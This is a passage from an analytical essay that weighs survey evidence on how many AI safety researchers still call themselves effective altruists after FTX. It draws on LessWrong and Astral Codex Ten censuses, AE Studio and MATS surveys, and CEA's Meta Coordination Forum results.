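Rethink Priorities warned about this problem, but pointed out that the bias could also run the other way, since people who were angry about FTX might have been keener than others to answer. Both probably happened. The follow-up a year later gives some evidence of which effect was stronger among the people it reached. Respondents whom the team could match across the two surveys had already been happier with EA after the collapse in 2022, with an average satisfaction of 7.4, compared with about 7.0 for everyone who answered then.

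Another reader suggested, based on the satisfaction scores, that the unhappiest people had stopped taking the survey. Between the two surveys, fewer people gave the community 9 or 10 out of 10 and more gave it 3 to 5, which would fit a fall in satisfaction. But the share giving it a 2 barely changed, and almost nobody gave it a 1 any more. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that this put too much weight on very small numbers at the bottom of the scale. He is right about that, but the reader's explanation may well be correct too.

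The team also compared the follow-up's respondents by how they had heard about it. People who came from elsewhere than the email, mostly the EA Forum, were less satisfied with the community and more likely to mention most kinds of complaint, especially about FTX and about diversity and inclusion. The team had expected this, because people who agree to receive more surveys tend to view the community favorably. The forum announcement also advertised the survey on harassment, which may have attracted people with concerns about how the community treated its members. Both groups, however, were more satisfied than they remembered being just after FTX collapsed.

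The recruitment channel therefore affected how unhappy the sample looked. It may also have affected the share who had stopped saying "EA" (31%), but the published comparison doesn't cover that question, and the forum group was small. Comparing the two channels also can't show much about the people who left, since even the unhappier group was still reading the EA Forum.

A survey that reached only people who stayed in the EA community could understate how many AI safety workers stopped using the EA name. Suppose that 1,000 AI safety workers used the name in October 2022, and that 200 of them then left the community and dropped the name but kept their jobs. If 31% of the 800 who stayed, or 248 people, also stopped using it, the survey would give a figure of 31%, while the true figure would be 448 out of 1,000, or about 45%. If only 50 people had left, the true figure would be about 34%.

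## The LessWrong census: yes, no or "sorta"

An AI safety researcher who has left the EA community may still read LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning, AI and other topics. It grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2009, and much of the early discussion of AI safety took place there. Its users run the census in most years. *The LessWrong Community Census* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with starting it. Other volunteers have since taken over, and a user called Screwtape has organised it since the 2022 edition.

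The LessWrong census doesn't depend on EA organisations to find respondents, so it can easily reach people who read no EA mailing lists or forums. In 2023, about 76% of respondents found the link on LessWrong itself and 17% on the chat service Discord. Only 4% had discovered LessWrong through an EA site, while 28.5% had discovered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The two communities clearly overlap, though, and in the early years more people seem to have come to EA through LessWrong. In the 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had heard of EA that way.

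### 28% or 63%

The 2023 census opened that December, about 13 months after FTX collapsed, and had 558 respondents. Of the 542 who answered the question about whether they considered themselves members of EA, 153 said yes (28.2%), 188 said "sorta" (34.7%) and 201 said no (37.1%).

The EA share is 28% if only a clear yes counts and 63% if "sorta" counts too. That gap of 35 percentage points is much larger than the sampling error on the 28%, which is about 4 points in either direction.

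Respondents also rated themselves as effective altruists on a seven-point scale. Of the 469 who did so, 208 (44%) put themselves above the midpoint, 89 (19%) at it and 172 (37%) below it. Only 33 (7%) chose the top of the scale. This question was about identity rather than membership, so the answers needn't match, but the share below the midpoint is almost exactly the share who said they weren't members. Most of the "sorta" group may have chosen 4 or 5, though the published totals don't show how any individual answered both questions.

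Respondents to the 2024 census also often chose "sorta" when asked about other communities, including LessWrong itself and Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog. So "sorta" doesn't necessarily mean "EA-adjacent", and its popularity may not be a result of FTX.

| Community, 2024 census | Yes | Sorta | No | "Sorta" as a share of yes and sorta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong | 45.5% | 42.4% | 12.1% | 48% |
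| Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% | 53% |
| Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% | 54% |
| AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% | 55% |
| Forecasting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 72% |

Even in the LessWrong census, 42% of respondents said they were only "sorta" members of LessWrong. These communities have no formal membership, and many people read a lot without going to meetups or knowing anybody. For most of the communities in the table, about half of those with some connection answered "sorta".

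"Sorta" was about as common an answer for EA as for AI alignment, which had no scandal comparable to FTX. If FTX had pushed many people from yes to "sorta", the answer would probably have been unusually common for EA. This is some evidence against reading the whole "sorta" group as embarrassed effective altruists, but it doesn't rule out relabelling. "Sorta" might have been rarer for EA before 2022, or people who wanted to drop the name might have switched directly from yes to no.

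### Comparing the census years

In 2013, 468 of the 1,351 people who answered the question, or 34.6%, said they were effective altruists. In 2023, 28.2% of those who answered said they were members of EA. The published figure for 2013 is 28.6%, which makes the share look almost unchanged, but its total includes people who skipped the question.

Blank answers are easy to mistake for "no". In the 2013 results, 71.4% of respondents did not say they identified with effective altruism, but about a quarter of them had left the question blank. One reader took the whole 71.4% to be rejecting effective altruism, and thought it ridiculous that so few people on a forum about rationality identified with it.

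The table below uses only people who answered the question, except in 2022, when the number who skipped it isn't clear.

| Census | Survey opened | Total respondents | Yes | Sorta | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | November 2013 | 1,636 | 34.6% | Not offered | 65.4% |
| 2013, plus first-time respondents from 2014 | November 2013 and October 2014 | 2,253 | 31.9% | Not offered | 68.1% |
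| 2022 | January 2023 | 186 | 74 people (39.8% of all respondents) | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | December 2023 | 558 | 28.2% | 34.7% | 37.1% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 279 | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |

The second row comes from *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, which combined the two years and left out people in the 2014 data who had taken an earlier census. The row therefore isn't a separate result for 2014, and most of the people in it also appear in the first row. The 2014 census had a second EA question, which the analysis also used to measure whether someone was an effective altruist. Only 45 of the 495 first-time respondents who answered it (about 9%) said yes.

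The largest census, in 2016, had 3,083 respondents. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* covers effective altruism, politics and forecasting. The organisers wanted to reach the "diaspora", people who had moved from LessWrong to other sites, so the sample would be awkward to compare with later ones.

Despite its name, the 2022 census launched on 30 January 2023, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of surveys on the site. FTX had gone bankrupt more than two months earlier, so the census was taken too late to measure what people thought just before the collapse.

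Its headline figure is misleading too. *2022 Survey Results* gives EA membership as 74 people, or 71.2%, but that is a percentage of about 104 people, not of all 186 respondents. The 104 were probably those who named at least one community related to LessWrong, which would leave out anyone who belonged to none. The 74 are about 40% of everyone who took the census, so comparing 71.2% with the 28.2% from the 2023 census would exaggerate any fall in membership. Even the 40% isn't comparable with the 2023 figure, because there is no separate 2022 figure for "sorta" and some of the other 112 people may have skipped the question.

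### Did "yes" become "sorta"?

The census can't show whether the share of respondents who call themselves effective altruists has changed since before FTX collapsed, because these earlier results have no middle answer. If the 542 people who answered in 2023 had been forced to choose between yes and no, about 35 of the 188 "sorta" respondents, or fewer than one in five, would have had to choose yes to match the 34.6% who said yes in 2013. If half of them had chosen yes, the yes share would have been about 46%. If none had, it would have stayed at 28%.

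Any of these outcomes is plausible, so the census results are compatible with a fall, a rise or no change in EA identification since 2013. Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to FTX, because a website's readership can change a lot in ten years. The share of respondents who gave AI as their field, for example, rose from 3% in 2013 to nearly 16% in 2023.

The 2023 and 2024 censuses used the same three answers, so they are easier to compare. "Yes" fell by about 2 points and "sorta" by about 4, while "no" rose by about 6. A move from "yes" to "sorta" would have raised the "sorta" share, unless at least as many people moved from "sorta" to "no". The changes may also be due to chance, since samples of this size are compatible with anything from a 1-point fall in "no" to a 13-point rise.

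The two groups of respondents also differed. In 2023, 31% said they had taken an earlier census, compared with 52% in 2024. Screwtape put less effort into promoting the 2024 census, and half as many people responded. In 2023, announcements on two rationalist podcasts had produced about as many responses as a banner on LessWrong's front page. A small change in the mix of podcast listeners and committed readers could change the EA share even if nobody changed their mind.

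The 2025 census opened on 7 December 2025, but LessWrong's index lists no results for it. Any results may be hard to compare with earlier ones, because in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape hoped to cover more of the places where rationalists gather outside LessWrong. If the 2025 sample is less attached to EA, that could be because it includes more people from those places.

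### Astral Codex Ten readers

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has its own reader survey, with a similar EA question and many more respondents. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took part. In what appear to be that survey's responses, 5,530 readers answered the question "Do you identify as an effective altruist?" Of these, 11.9% said yes, 33.5% said "sorta" and 54.7% said no.

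Astral Codex Ten readers were less than half as likely as LessWrong users surveyed at about the same time to answer yes when asked if they identified as effective altruists, but slightly more likely to answer "sorta". When both answers are counted, the relative gap is much smaller, with 57% of LessWrong users and 45% of Astral Codex Ten readers identifying at least partly as effective altruists.

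Some of the difference probably comes from the audiences. Every subscriber to the blog gets the survey by email, including people who read it for the psychiatry or the politics. The wording may also matter, because "identify as an effective altruist" sounds more personal than being a member of a community. These readers were just as hesitant to call themselves rationalists. 12.7% said yes and 43.6% said "sorta", although Alexander is one of the best-known rationalist writers.

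The ACX survey could be more useful than the LessWrong census for measuring change. It has thousands of respondents each time, so chance would move the 11.9% by less than 1 point. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) also links to results from 2020, when 8,043 people took part and FTX was still a young company. If the 2020 survey asked the same EA question with the same three answers, comparing the two years would show whether readers had moved from yes to "sorta". The result would still describe blog readers, very few of whom can be AI safety workers.

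### How many respondents work on AI safety?

Most people who take the LessWrong census don't work on AI safety either. In 2023, 82 of the 526 people who named the field they worked or studied in chose "Computers (AI)". The category includes students and engineers who make AI systems more capable. It probably leaves out many people in AI governance, who might choose law, philosophy or "other". Only 36 respondents worked at nonprofits of any kind, so the census can't have reached many people at AI safety nonprofits.

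The published results don't show how the 82 people in AI answered the EA question, and nobody else seems to have published that breakdown. It should be possible to calculate it for those who agreed to share their answers, because Screwtape released their individual responses. But the group is small, so the result would be imprecise. If 23 of the 82 had said yes, matching the full sample's 28%, the true share in the wider group they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

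The margin of error grows quickly if the group is narrowed to AI safety. If 20 of the 82 worked on safety and about 28% of them said yes, the margin would be about 20 points, so the true share of effective altruists in the field could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to almost half. Change would be hard to measure even without narrowing the group. Only 41 people chose the AI category in 2024, so their yes share would have to differ from the 2023 figure by around 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. These margins also assume that respondents are a random sample, but they are volunteers.

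The question about AI alignment in the 2024 census may be a better way to find people close to the field. A year earlier, many respondents wrote in AI safety as another community they belonged to, which surprised Screwtape, who hadn't thought of it as a community. Sixteen people named EA as the most important community in their lives, and five named AI safety. At least a few respondents evidently saw AI safety as its own community, not just a part of EA.

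In 2024, 62 people said they were members of the AI alignment community, and 69 said they were members of EA. The totals don't show how many people belonged to both groups, which could be anywhere from none to all 62. Someone with the individual answers could count them in a few minutes. That count would be one of the more useful results from the census, although a member of the alignment community may follow the field without working in it.

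The clearest published link between the EA label and AI safety in these surveys comes from donations in 2013. Self-described effective altruists reported giving an average of $800 that year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, or to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Other respondents gave an average of $53. A few large donors must account for most of this difference, because at least three-quarters of all respondents gave nothing to either organisation. *LWer Effective Altruism donations* found a much smaller gap in median giving to all charities, with $100 for self-described effective altruists and $42.50 for other respondents.

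## Surveys of alignment researchers and trainees

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems behave as people intend. It surveyed effective altruists at the same time. About 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists took part, and AE Studio found almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

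AE Studio used its two surveys to compare the personalities, values and opinions of alignment researchers and effective altruists. It did not set out to measure how much the two communities overlap, so the surveys don't show how many alignment researchers call themselves effective altruists.

### Two communities, two questionnaires

AE Studio meant the second survey for members of the EA community who were not involved in technical alignment. An alignment researcher who also considered herself an effective altruist belonged in the first survey and would be counted only as a researcher. The sample sizes, 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists, therefore don't show how many of the researchers were effective altruists.

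One reader commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* saw no good way to handle alignment researchers with EA ties. Adding them to the EA sample would bias it towards alignment, while leaving them out would bias it away from alignment, since few people would fill in both forms. AE Studio agreed that some overlap was unavoidable, but said its main results held when it filtered the samples differently.

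AE Studio also compared how involved the two groups said they were in alignment. The answers were so different that it thought the two samples must be completely separate. This is good evidence that few people took both surveys, but it doesn't show that few of the researchers were effective altruists, because it comes from asking effective altruists about alignment. To measure the overlap, AE Studio would have had to ask alignment researchers about EA.

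The split may also have affected the makeup of the EA sample. Its members rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus. A commenter who works on the much larger EA Survey found this surprising. In that survey, more than 500 people employed by EA organisations and about 800 doing direct work had given AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions, since a cause can be "promising" without deserving the most money, for example.

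Wording probably explains some of the gap, but AE Studio had also directed the effective altruists who worked on technical alignment to the researcher survey. They are presumably among the people in EA who rate AI risk most highly. If many of them took that survey instead, the EA sample would look less interested in AI than the community was. This would be consistent with a large overlap between the two communities, but it wouldn't show how large the overlap is.

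### Looking for a question about EA

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a three-part questionnaire for alignment researchers. The first part covered demographics, respondents' roles and how much they had engaged with the alignment research community. The second measured personality and moral values. In the third, researchers rated statements about alignment, such as whether current research was on track to solve it, and predicted how the community as a whole would respond.

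No question about EA affiliation appears in that description or in the published results. AE Studio's reply to the reader who asked about overlap also suggests that there wasn't one. The reader seemed to assume that some researchers had "indicated an affiliation with EA", and AE Studio would probably have cited those answers if it had them, but it cited the question about alignment instead. According to the *alignment survey dashboard*, the project's code repository, the anonymised answers to both surveys are public, so anyone can check them for an unreported question.

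Respondents to the EA questionnaire did rate statements about whether EA was a force for good in the world and whether the FTX crisis reflected deeper problems with EA's philosophy or community. Their answers about FTX were spread almost evenly around the middle of the scale. Asking the researchers to rate the same two statements would have shown whether they thought worse of EA than people inside the movement did. It would also have helped explain why some of them avoided the label, though not how many used it.

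AE Studio's definition of an "actively involved" effective altruist didn't depend on the label either. The invitation to the EA survey asked for anyone affiliated with EA, but the form counted people as actively involved only if they worked more than five hours a week on an EA cause. One reader had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, gave away all income above a cap and volunteered for an animal charity, but didn't qualify. AE Studio still wanted this reader's answers, but would not make a donation for them. An employee of a malaria charity who had no interest in EA could have met the threshold.

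### Politics and moral values

The two groups differed in several ways that might look like clues to who is an effective altruist.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Politically conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Male | 84% | 60% |
| Age | Mostly under 30 | Mostly over 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |
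| Moral value on which the group scored higher | Liberty | Compassion |

"Liberty" here means valuing individual freedom and resisting heavy government control. The differences in liberty and compassion were too large to attribute to chance, and they suggest that the average alignment researcher thinks somewhat differently from the average effective altruist who works on something else. They don't show what percentage of researchers call themselves effective altruists.

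The share of alignment researchers who are effective altruists can't be worked out from AE Studio's figures on politics, because AE Studio didn't separate the effective altruists from the other researchers. Suppose that 80% of the effective altruists who do alignment research are progressive, the same share as among other effective altruists. If half of the remaining researchers are progressive, about 17% of all researchers must be effective altruists to produce the overall figure of 55%. If only a fifth of the remaining researchers are progressive, about 58% of all researchers must be effective altruists.

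The assumption about the 80% could easily be wrong too. The researchers were younger and far more likely to be men, and either difference could affect their politics regardless of their views on EA. If effective altruists in alignment research have the same politics as their colleagues, the 55% is compatible with any share of effective altruists in the field.

The difference in compassion could also reflect which causes people chose rather than whether they accept the EA label. Many people in the EA sample had chosen to work on poverty or animal suffering, and people who choose those causes may score higher on compassion than people who choose a technical problem. On liberty, most people in both groups scored near the middle of the scale, so an individual score would be a poor guide to which survey someone had taken, let alone to what they called themselves.

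### Were they really alignment researchers?

A critic who gave up halfway through the researchers' questionnaire doubted that the respondents were what most people would think of as alignment researchers. The critic found the form long, with too many compulsory questions that seemed uninteresting, and thought that a little-known, for-profit newcomer would struggle to get answers, or candid ones, from many people in the field. The critic also suggested, while admitting that this was speculation, that the people who did finish probably valued their time less. They would tend to be junior, less involved and often not fully employed in alignment, and those who said they led organisations would mostly lead small or informal ones.

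AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers were receiving some funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The survey had at least one respondent from each of many organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. AE Studio also argued that the survey was worth a busy person's time, because the form took about 15 minutes and each eligible response earned $40 for charity, or $160 an hour.

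The reply shows that most respondents weren't hobbyists, but not that they were typical of the field. A single engineer would be enough to put OpenAI on the list, which also includes MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Astra Fellowship, all of which train newcomers. AE Studio's own figures suggest that the critic was partly right about experience. If 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year but only 40% had been involved for two years or more, around a third were in their second year and a quarter were newer. But the field was growing quickly, so a representative sample would also have included many newcomers.

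The $40 donation may not have attracted many senior people either. After AE Studio announced the survey, one respondent reported that it had taken 30 minutes, or perhaps 15 without the optional written answers. At 30 minutes, the donation was worth $80 an hour, and a well-paid researcher at an AI company could give $40 to charity without taking the survey.

The donation clearly did matter to some people. One respondent heard about the survey in AI Safety Camp's chat group when the camp's funding was in doubt, and was strongly motivated by the money. This person was unsure whether they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 researchers who directed a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, more than any other organisation. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had reported being involved with the camp, and that others had a reason to choose it because it had publicly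 asked for money.

The dispute matters for some of the survey's results. The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If experience affects opinions about a pause that much, it could also affect how people feel about EA, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Somebody who entered the field in 2023 after trying ChatGPT may never have been involved in EA, while somebody who entered in 2017 may have come through EA and later dropped the name.

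AE Studio's recruitment channels are a bigger problem for estimating ties to EA than its respondents' seniority. Even a perfectly worded question about the EA label would have reached mostly the part of the field that still visits LessWrong and the EA Forum.

### What training programmes ask

If the share of effective altruists in AI safety is falling because newcomers come from outside the movement, the change should appear first in training programmes. These programmes already survey participants, but mostly about careers.

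MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. About 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI could do), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. They are therefore a much better sample of people in the field than the readers of a forum or a blog. MATS reported on their jobs, publications, collaborators and plans, but not on whether they were effective altruists. One alum credited the programme with making them much more "in the alignment world", and another said it had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. Both wrote about AI safety as a community in its own right, as some LessWrong users had in the 2023 census.

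MATS has also tried to recruit from a wider range of sources. For its summer 2023 cohort, it advertised on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups. When it described the change, it had not yet seen a flood of applicants from the new channels. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks the number of applicants, their education and whether they are still students, and a companion analysis covers gender and race, but neither includes ties to EA.

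About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, so asking applicants one extra question could have produced a larger sample of aspiring AI safety researchers than all the surveys in this section combined. An anonymous form sent after the decisions would work better than the application form, where candidates would try to guess which answer the mentors wanted. Rejected candidates might be less willing to respond, though.

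Two surveys of people at an earlier stage also have no reported results about EA. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes answers from 61 people surveyed about AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact's introductory course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding. The same analysis covers a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. The survey asked what information people lacked, what would help them, and why they weren't working on AI safety.

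The AI Safety Support survey at least reached people beyond the usual forums. One of the people who ran it estimated, based on the timing of responses, that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. A question about EA would have been especially useful in this survey, because someone who discovers AI safety through a video may not know that the movement exists. There seems to be no published figure on AI Safety Camp participants' ties to EA.

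### 80,000 Hours users

80,000 Hours did ask about EA in its 2022 user survey, using the same five-level engagement scale as the EA Survey.

| Engagement with EA | Share of 80,000 Hours respondents |
| --- | --- |
| High | 15% |
| Considerable | 23% |
| Moderate | 34% |
| Mild | 24% |
| None | 4% |

The top two levels together account for 38%, compared with about 49% in the 2020 EA Survey. One would expect a lower share from an audience that includes people who came for career advice and never joined anything. Sixty-one percent of respondents had already heard of EA when they first came across 80,000 Hours.

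The scale suits this audience poorly because it counts use of the 80,000 Hours website and podcast as engagement with EA. A machine learning engineer who listens only to the interviews about AI could reasonably choose "moderate" without having attended an EA event or read anything else about the movement, so it is not surprising that only 4% reported no engagement.

80,000 Hours also asked whether respondents broadly agreed with EA's basic ideas, so the survey covers engagement and belief but not whether they call themselves effective altruists. It doesn't single out AI safety workers either. About 59% of respondents ticked AI safety and policy as among the world's most pressing problems, but they could tick as many as they liked, and 49% ticked climate change. The published summary doesn't break down engagement by respondents' jobs or by the problems they chose.

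Recruitment probably biased the engagement figures in both directions. 80,000 Hours advertised on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where it could reach casual users. It also posted on the EA Forum, emailed everyone it had advised, and sent personal messages to people its programmes had helped.

### A survey that started from machine learning

Severin Field recruited very differently for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom responded. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, about 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and another 20 or so were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Field didn't rely on an EA forum or mailing list, so a question about EA would have been informative about AI researchers in general.

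Field reports no question about whether respondents considered themselves effective altruists. The reported questions covered what people worked on, how soon they wanted society to build human-level AI, how familiar they were with various technical ideas, and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The closest measure of community ties is a question about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. About 77% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Most of that group had probably read little of the writing that the rationalist community grew out of, but a person can be an effective altruist without having read it, or know the term and dislike the movement.

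The wide recruitment also brought in very few AI safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people if that percentage applies to all 111. Only seven of them may have rated the nine statements, since the group's average scores are all multiples of one-seventh.

Most of these safety researchers came from a separate source, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey. ERA's account of one of its hiring rounds said that applicants had most often heard about the fellowship through personal connections and EA community sources. Because of how they had found the fellowship, the safety researchers in Field's sample were more likely to have EA ties than the conference authors were. But hearing about a job through an EA newsletter doesn't make somebody an effective altruist, and the people who apply may differ from those who get in.

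Even with a question about the label, seven safety researchers would have been too few to show how common it is. If four of the seven had said they were effective altruists, the true share among similar researchers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 84%. That range accounts only for chance, and most of the seven had also come through the same fellowship, which adds more uncertainty.

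## Surveys of AI safety leaders

The closest anyone has come to asking experienced AI safety staff about EA was in 2023, and the questions were about what EA did for the field, not who belonged to EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was preparing the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting that September of about 40 people who made decisions about building the EA community. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), CEA summarized AI safety experts' views for the invitees. Among other things, CEA wanted to know how EA and AI safety should relate.

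Justen and colleagues sent the survey to 54 experts and got 19 replies. The 54 worked at AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, at research groups such as Redwood Research, FAR AI, GovAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities. This list doesn't show how many of the 19 respondents worked at a company, because it covers everyone who received the survey. Of the 19, eight did only technical work, eight did only governance and strategy, and three did both. Each category included grantmakers and recruiters for the field as well as researchers.

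The published results don't include any answers about whether the experts considered themselves effective altruists.

### Advice to drop the brand

Most respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Most also thought that engaging with EA, for example by going to EA Global or being active in an EA student group, generally improves people's safety work, meaning that it makes the work more likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They were asked to compare equally talented people. The 14 ratings had a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers varied) of 1.0.

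Justen and colleagues didn't print the scale beside these figures, but it was almost certainly 1 to 7. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 4.9 would require nearly all 14 people to choose 5, and the standard deviation couldn't be much above 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, 4.9 would be below the midpoint, which is hard to square with a majority thinking EA was helpful. CEA also used a 1 to 7 scale for other questions about EA and AI safety that year.

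If that is right, 4.9 is just under one point above neutral. The experts were mildly positive about EA's effect on people's work. About five of them said sustained contact with EA helped most people, for example by teaching them to reason carefully, take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Respondents also said EA could make a researcher look like a member of a cult, or steer promising people into abstract work that led nowhere.

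A wider group of experts might not have given even mild approval. Justen and colleagues warned that CEA was less likely to know experts who think EA makes people's safety work worse.

The respondents' ties to CEA are a weaker reason to dismiss their advice about the brand. People whom CEA staff know well should, if anything, be unusually comfortable with the EA name, yet most of them advised organisations to drop it. Experts further from EA would not necessarily have agreed even more strongly, since someone who distrusts the movement might prefer its organisations to keep the name so that everyone can see who is behind them.

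Respondents also rated how non-EAs doing important AI safety work view EA. The mean of the 13 answers was 4.0, the middle of a 7-point scale, with favourable and unfavourable answers evenly balanced and several neutral ones. These ratings are second-hand. An expert with two colleagues outside EA counted as much as one with 50, and people may be politer about EA in front of a colleague who attends EA conferences. The question also did not measure how many non-EAs there were.

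The view that AI safety should drop the EA brand was among the technical group's strongest, but it was not in the governance group's top three. Governance staff might be expected to worry most about the name, since they deal with officials and journalists. They felt most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA. Justen and colleagues thought there was a reasonable chance that such differences meant little, because each group had so few people.

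### Influence without the name

Someone can consistently value EA and advise against using its name, because the name mostly affects people who know little else about an organisation, while EA's ideas and contacts affect the people inside it. Two of the experts were happy with what organisations such as CEA and 80,000 Hours were doing for AI safety, as long as they didn't associate the field too strongly with EA.

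A hypothetical charity, EA Policy Fellows, trains people for government jobs in AI policy. Its director learned to compare problems in an EA reading group and recruits half her staff at EA Global. After two officials decline to meet her because they have read about FTX, she renames the charity the AI Policy Fellowship. Anyone measuring EA's influence by counting organisations with "EA" in their names would record a loss, although the charity's staff, funder, reading list and teaching have not changed.

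The organisation's new name could also change survey answers years later. Future fellows may absorb EA's way of setting priorities without learning where it came from, and would then truthfully say they are not effective altruists. The share of the field that identifies as effective altruist would fall because of these new recruits, even if nobody had given up the label.

The leaders of EA's own organisations seem to want something like this. CEA put many of the same statements to the 45 people it had invited to the 2023 forum, and 41 replied. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Post Event Summary* reports that 39 people leading EA community-building organisations and projects attended the 2024 forum. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* surveyed 25 of them. In the table, the figures for 2023 are means on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

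| Statement | AI safety experts, 2023 | EA leaders, 2023 | EA leaders, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA | Among the strongest views of both technical and governance staff | 5.7 | Strongest agreement of all |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume EA frameworks | Among the strongest views of governance staff | 5.4 | Strong agreement |
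| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | Majority agreed | 5.4 | Strong agreement, with very little dissent |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | Divided | 4.6 | Fairly strong agreement, with many neutral answers |
| EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | Divided | No clear consensus | Slightly more disagreement than agreement |

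In 2024, EA's leaders thought that most AI safety outreach should leave EA out, but that some EA principles should be at the core of the field. They were given the example of scope sensitivity, which means caring about a problem in proportion to its size. If AI safety develops as they want, newcomers will learn EA principles but may never hear the name. Label use would then be a particularly poor measure of EA's influence, because the leaders would have deliberately separated the principles from the name.

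Some invitees to the 2023 forum were uncomfortable with this. One thought EA should own its history, including FTX, and didn't want people to switch to AI safety for bad reasons. Others thought projects should at least be clear about whether they were promoting EA principles or AI safety. Invitees also rated how much they had changed their work because of FTX, from 1 (no change) to 7 (a very significant change), and the average was 4.2. The rating doesn't show whether using the EA name less was among the changes.

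Agreement that EA should promote AI safety above its other ideas (the last row of the table) fell by more than one point, the only statistically significant change between the two years. EA's leaders may have become more eager to keep the movement broad, but Rethink Priorities cautioned that the two forums had different attendees. In 2024 CEA chose attendees with a particular focus on EA branding and funding.

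### What brought people into the field

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has better evidence of EA's influence on individuals, from a 2023 survey similar to its 2020 one. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, gives results for 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at important technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. As in 2020, Coefficient Giving asked each person for their four most important influences.

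A quarter of them named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named EA Global or its locally organised version, EAGx. These answers don't show who called themselves effective altruists. They are also an imprecise measure of EA's influence, because the results table combines all university groups, and some universities have AI safety groups as well as EA groups.

Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that they might then name in their answers. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have brought programmes it funds to mind. The percentages are therefore probably too high for the field as a whole, by an unknown amount.

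The same author believes that people doing important AI safety work before 2023 were much more likely to have come to it through EA, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but the author's job is to fund routes into the field. If it is correct, most people senior enough to be on CEA's list in 2023 must have entered the field when EA was a more common way in, so even a perfect survey of leaders could overstate EA ties among the people joining today.

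### The 2026 summit

CEA also runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders who work on existential risk. Its name doesn't mention EA, and one reader of the 2026 survey results asked what the summit was and whether it took place at EA Global.

The survey went to attendees in February 2026, and the results cover the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median estimate was 2033 for the year by which there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents overall leaned very slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the risk of AI itself taking over, mostly because of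 those who expected advanced AI to arrive later.

The published results don't show whether attendees identified with EA, and this can't be inferred from their other answers. A machine learning professor who has never read anything about EA could give a higher estimate of the risk than a committed effective altruist.

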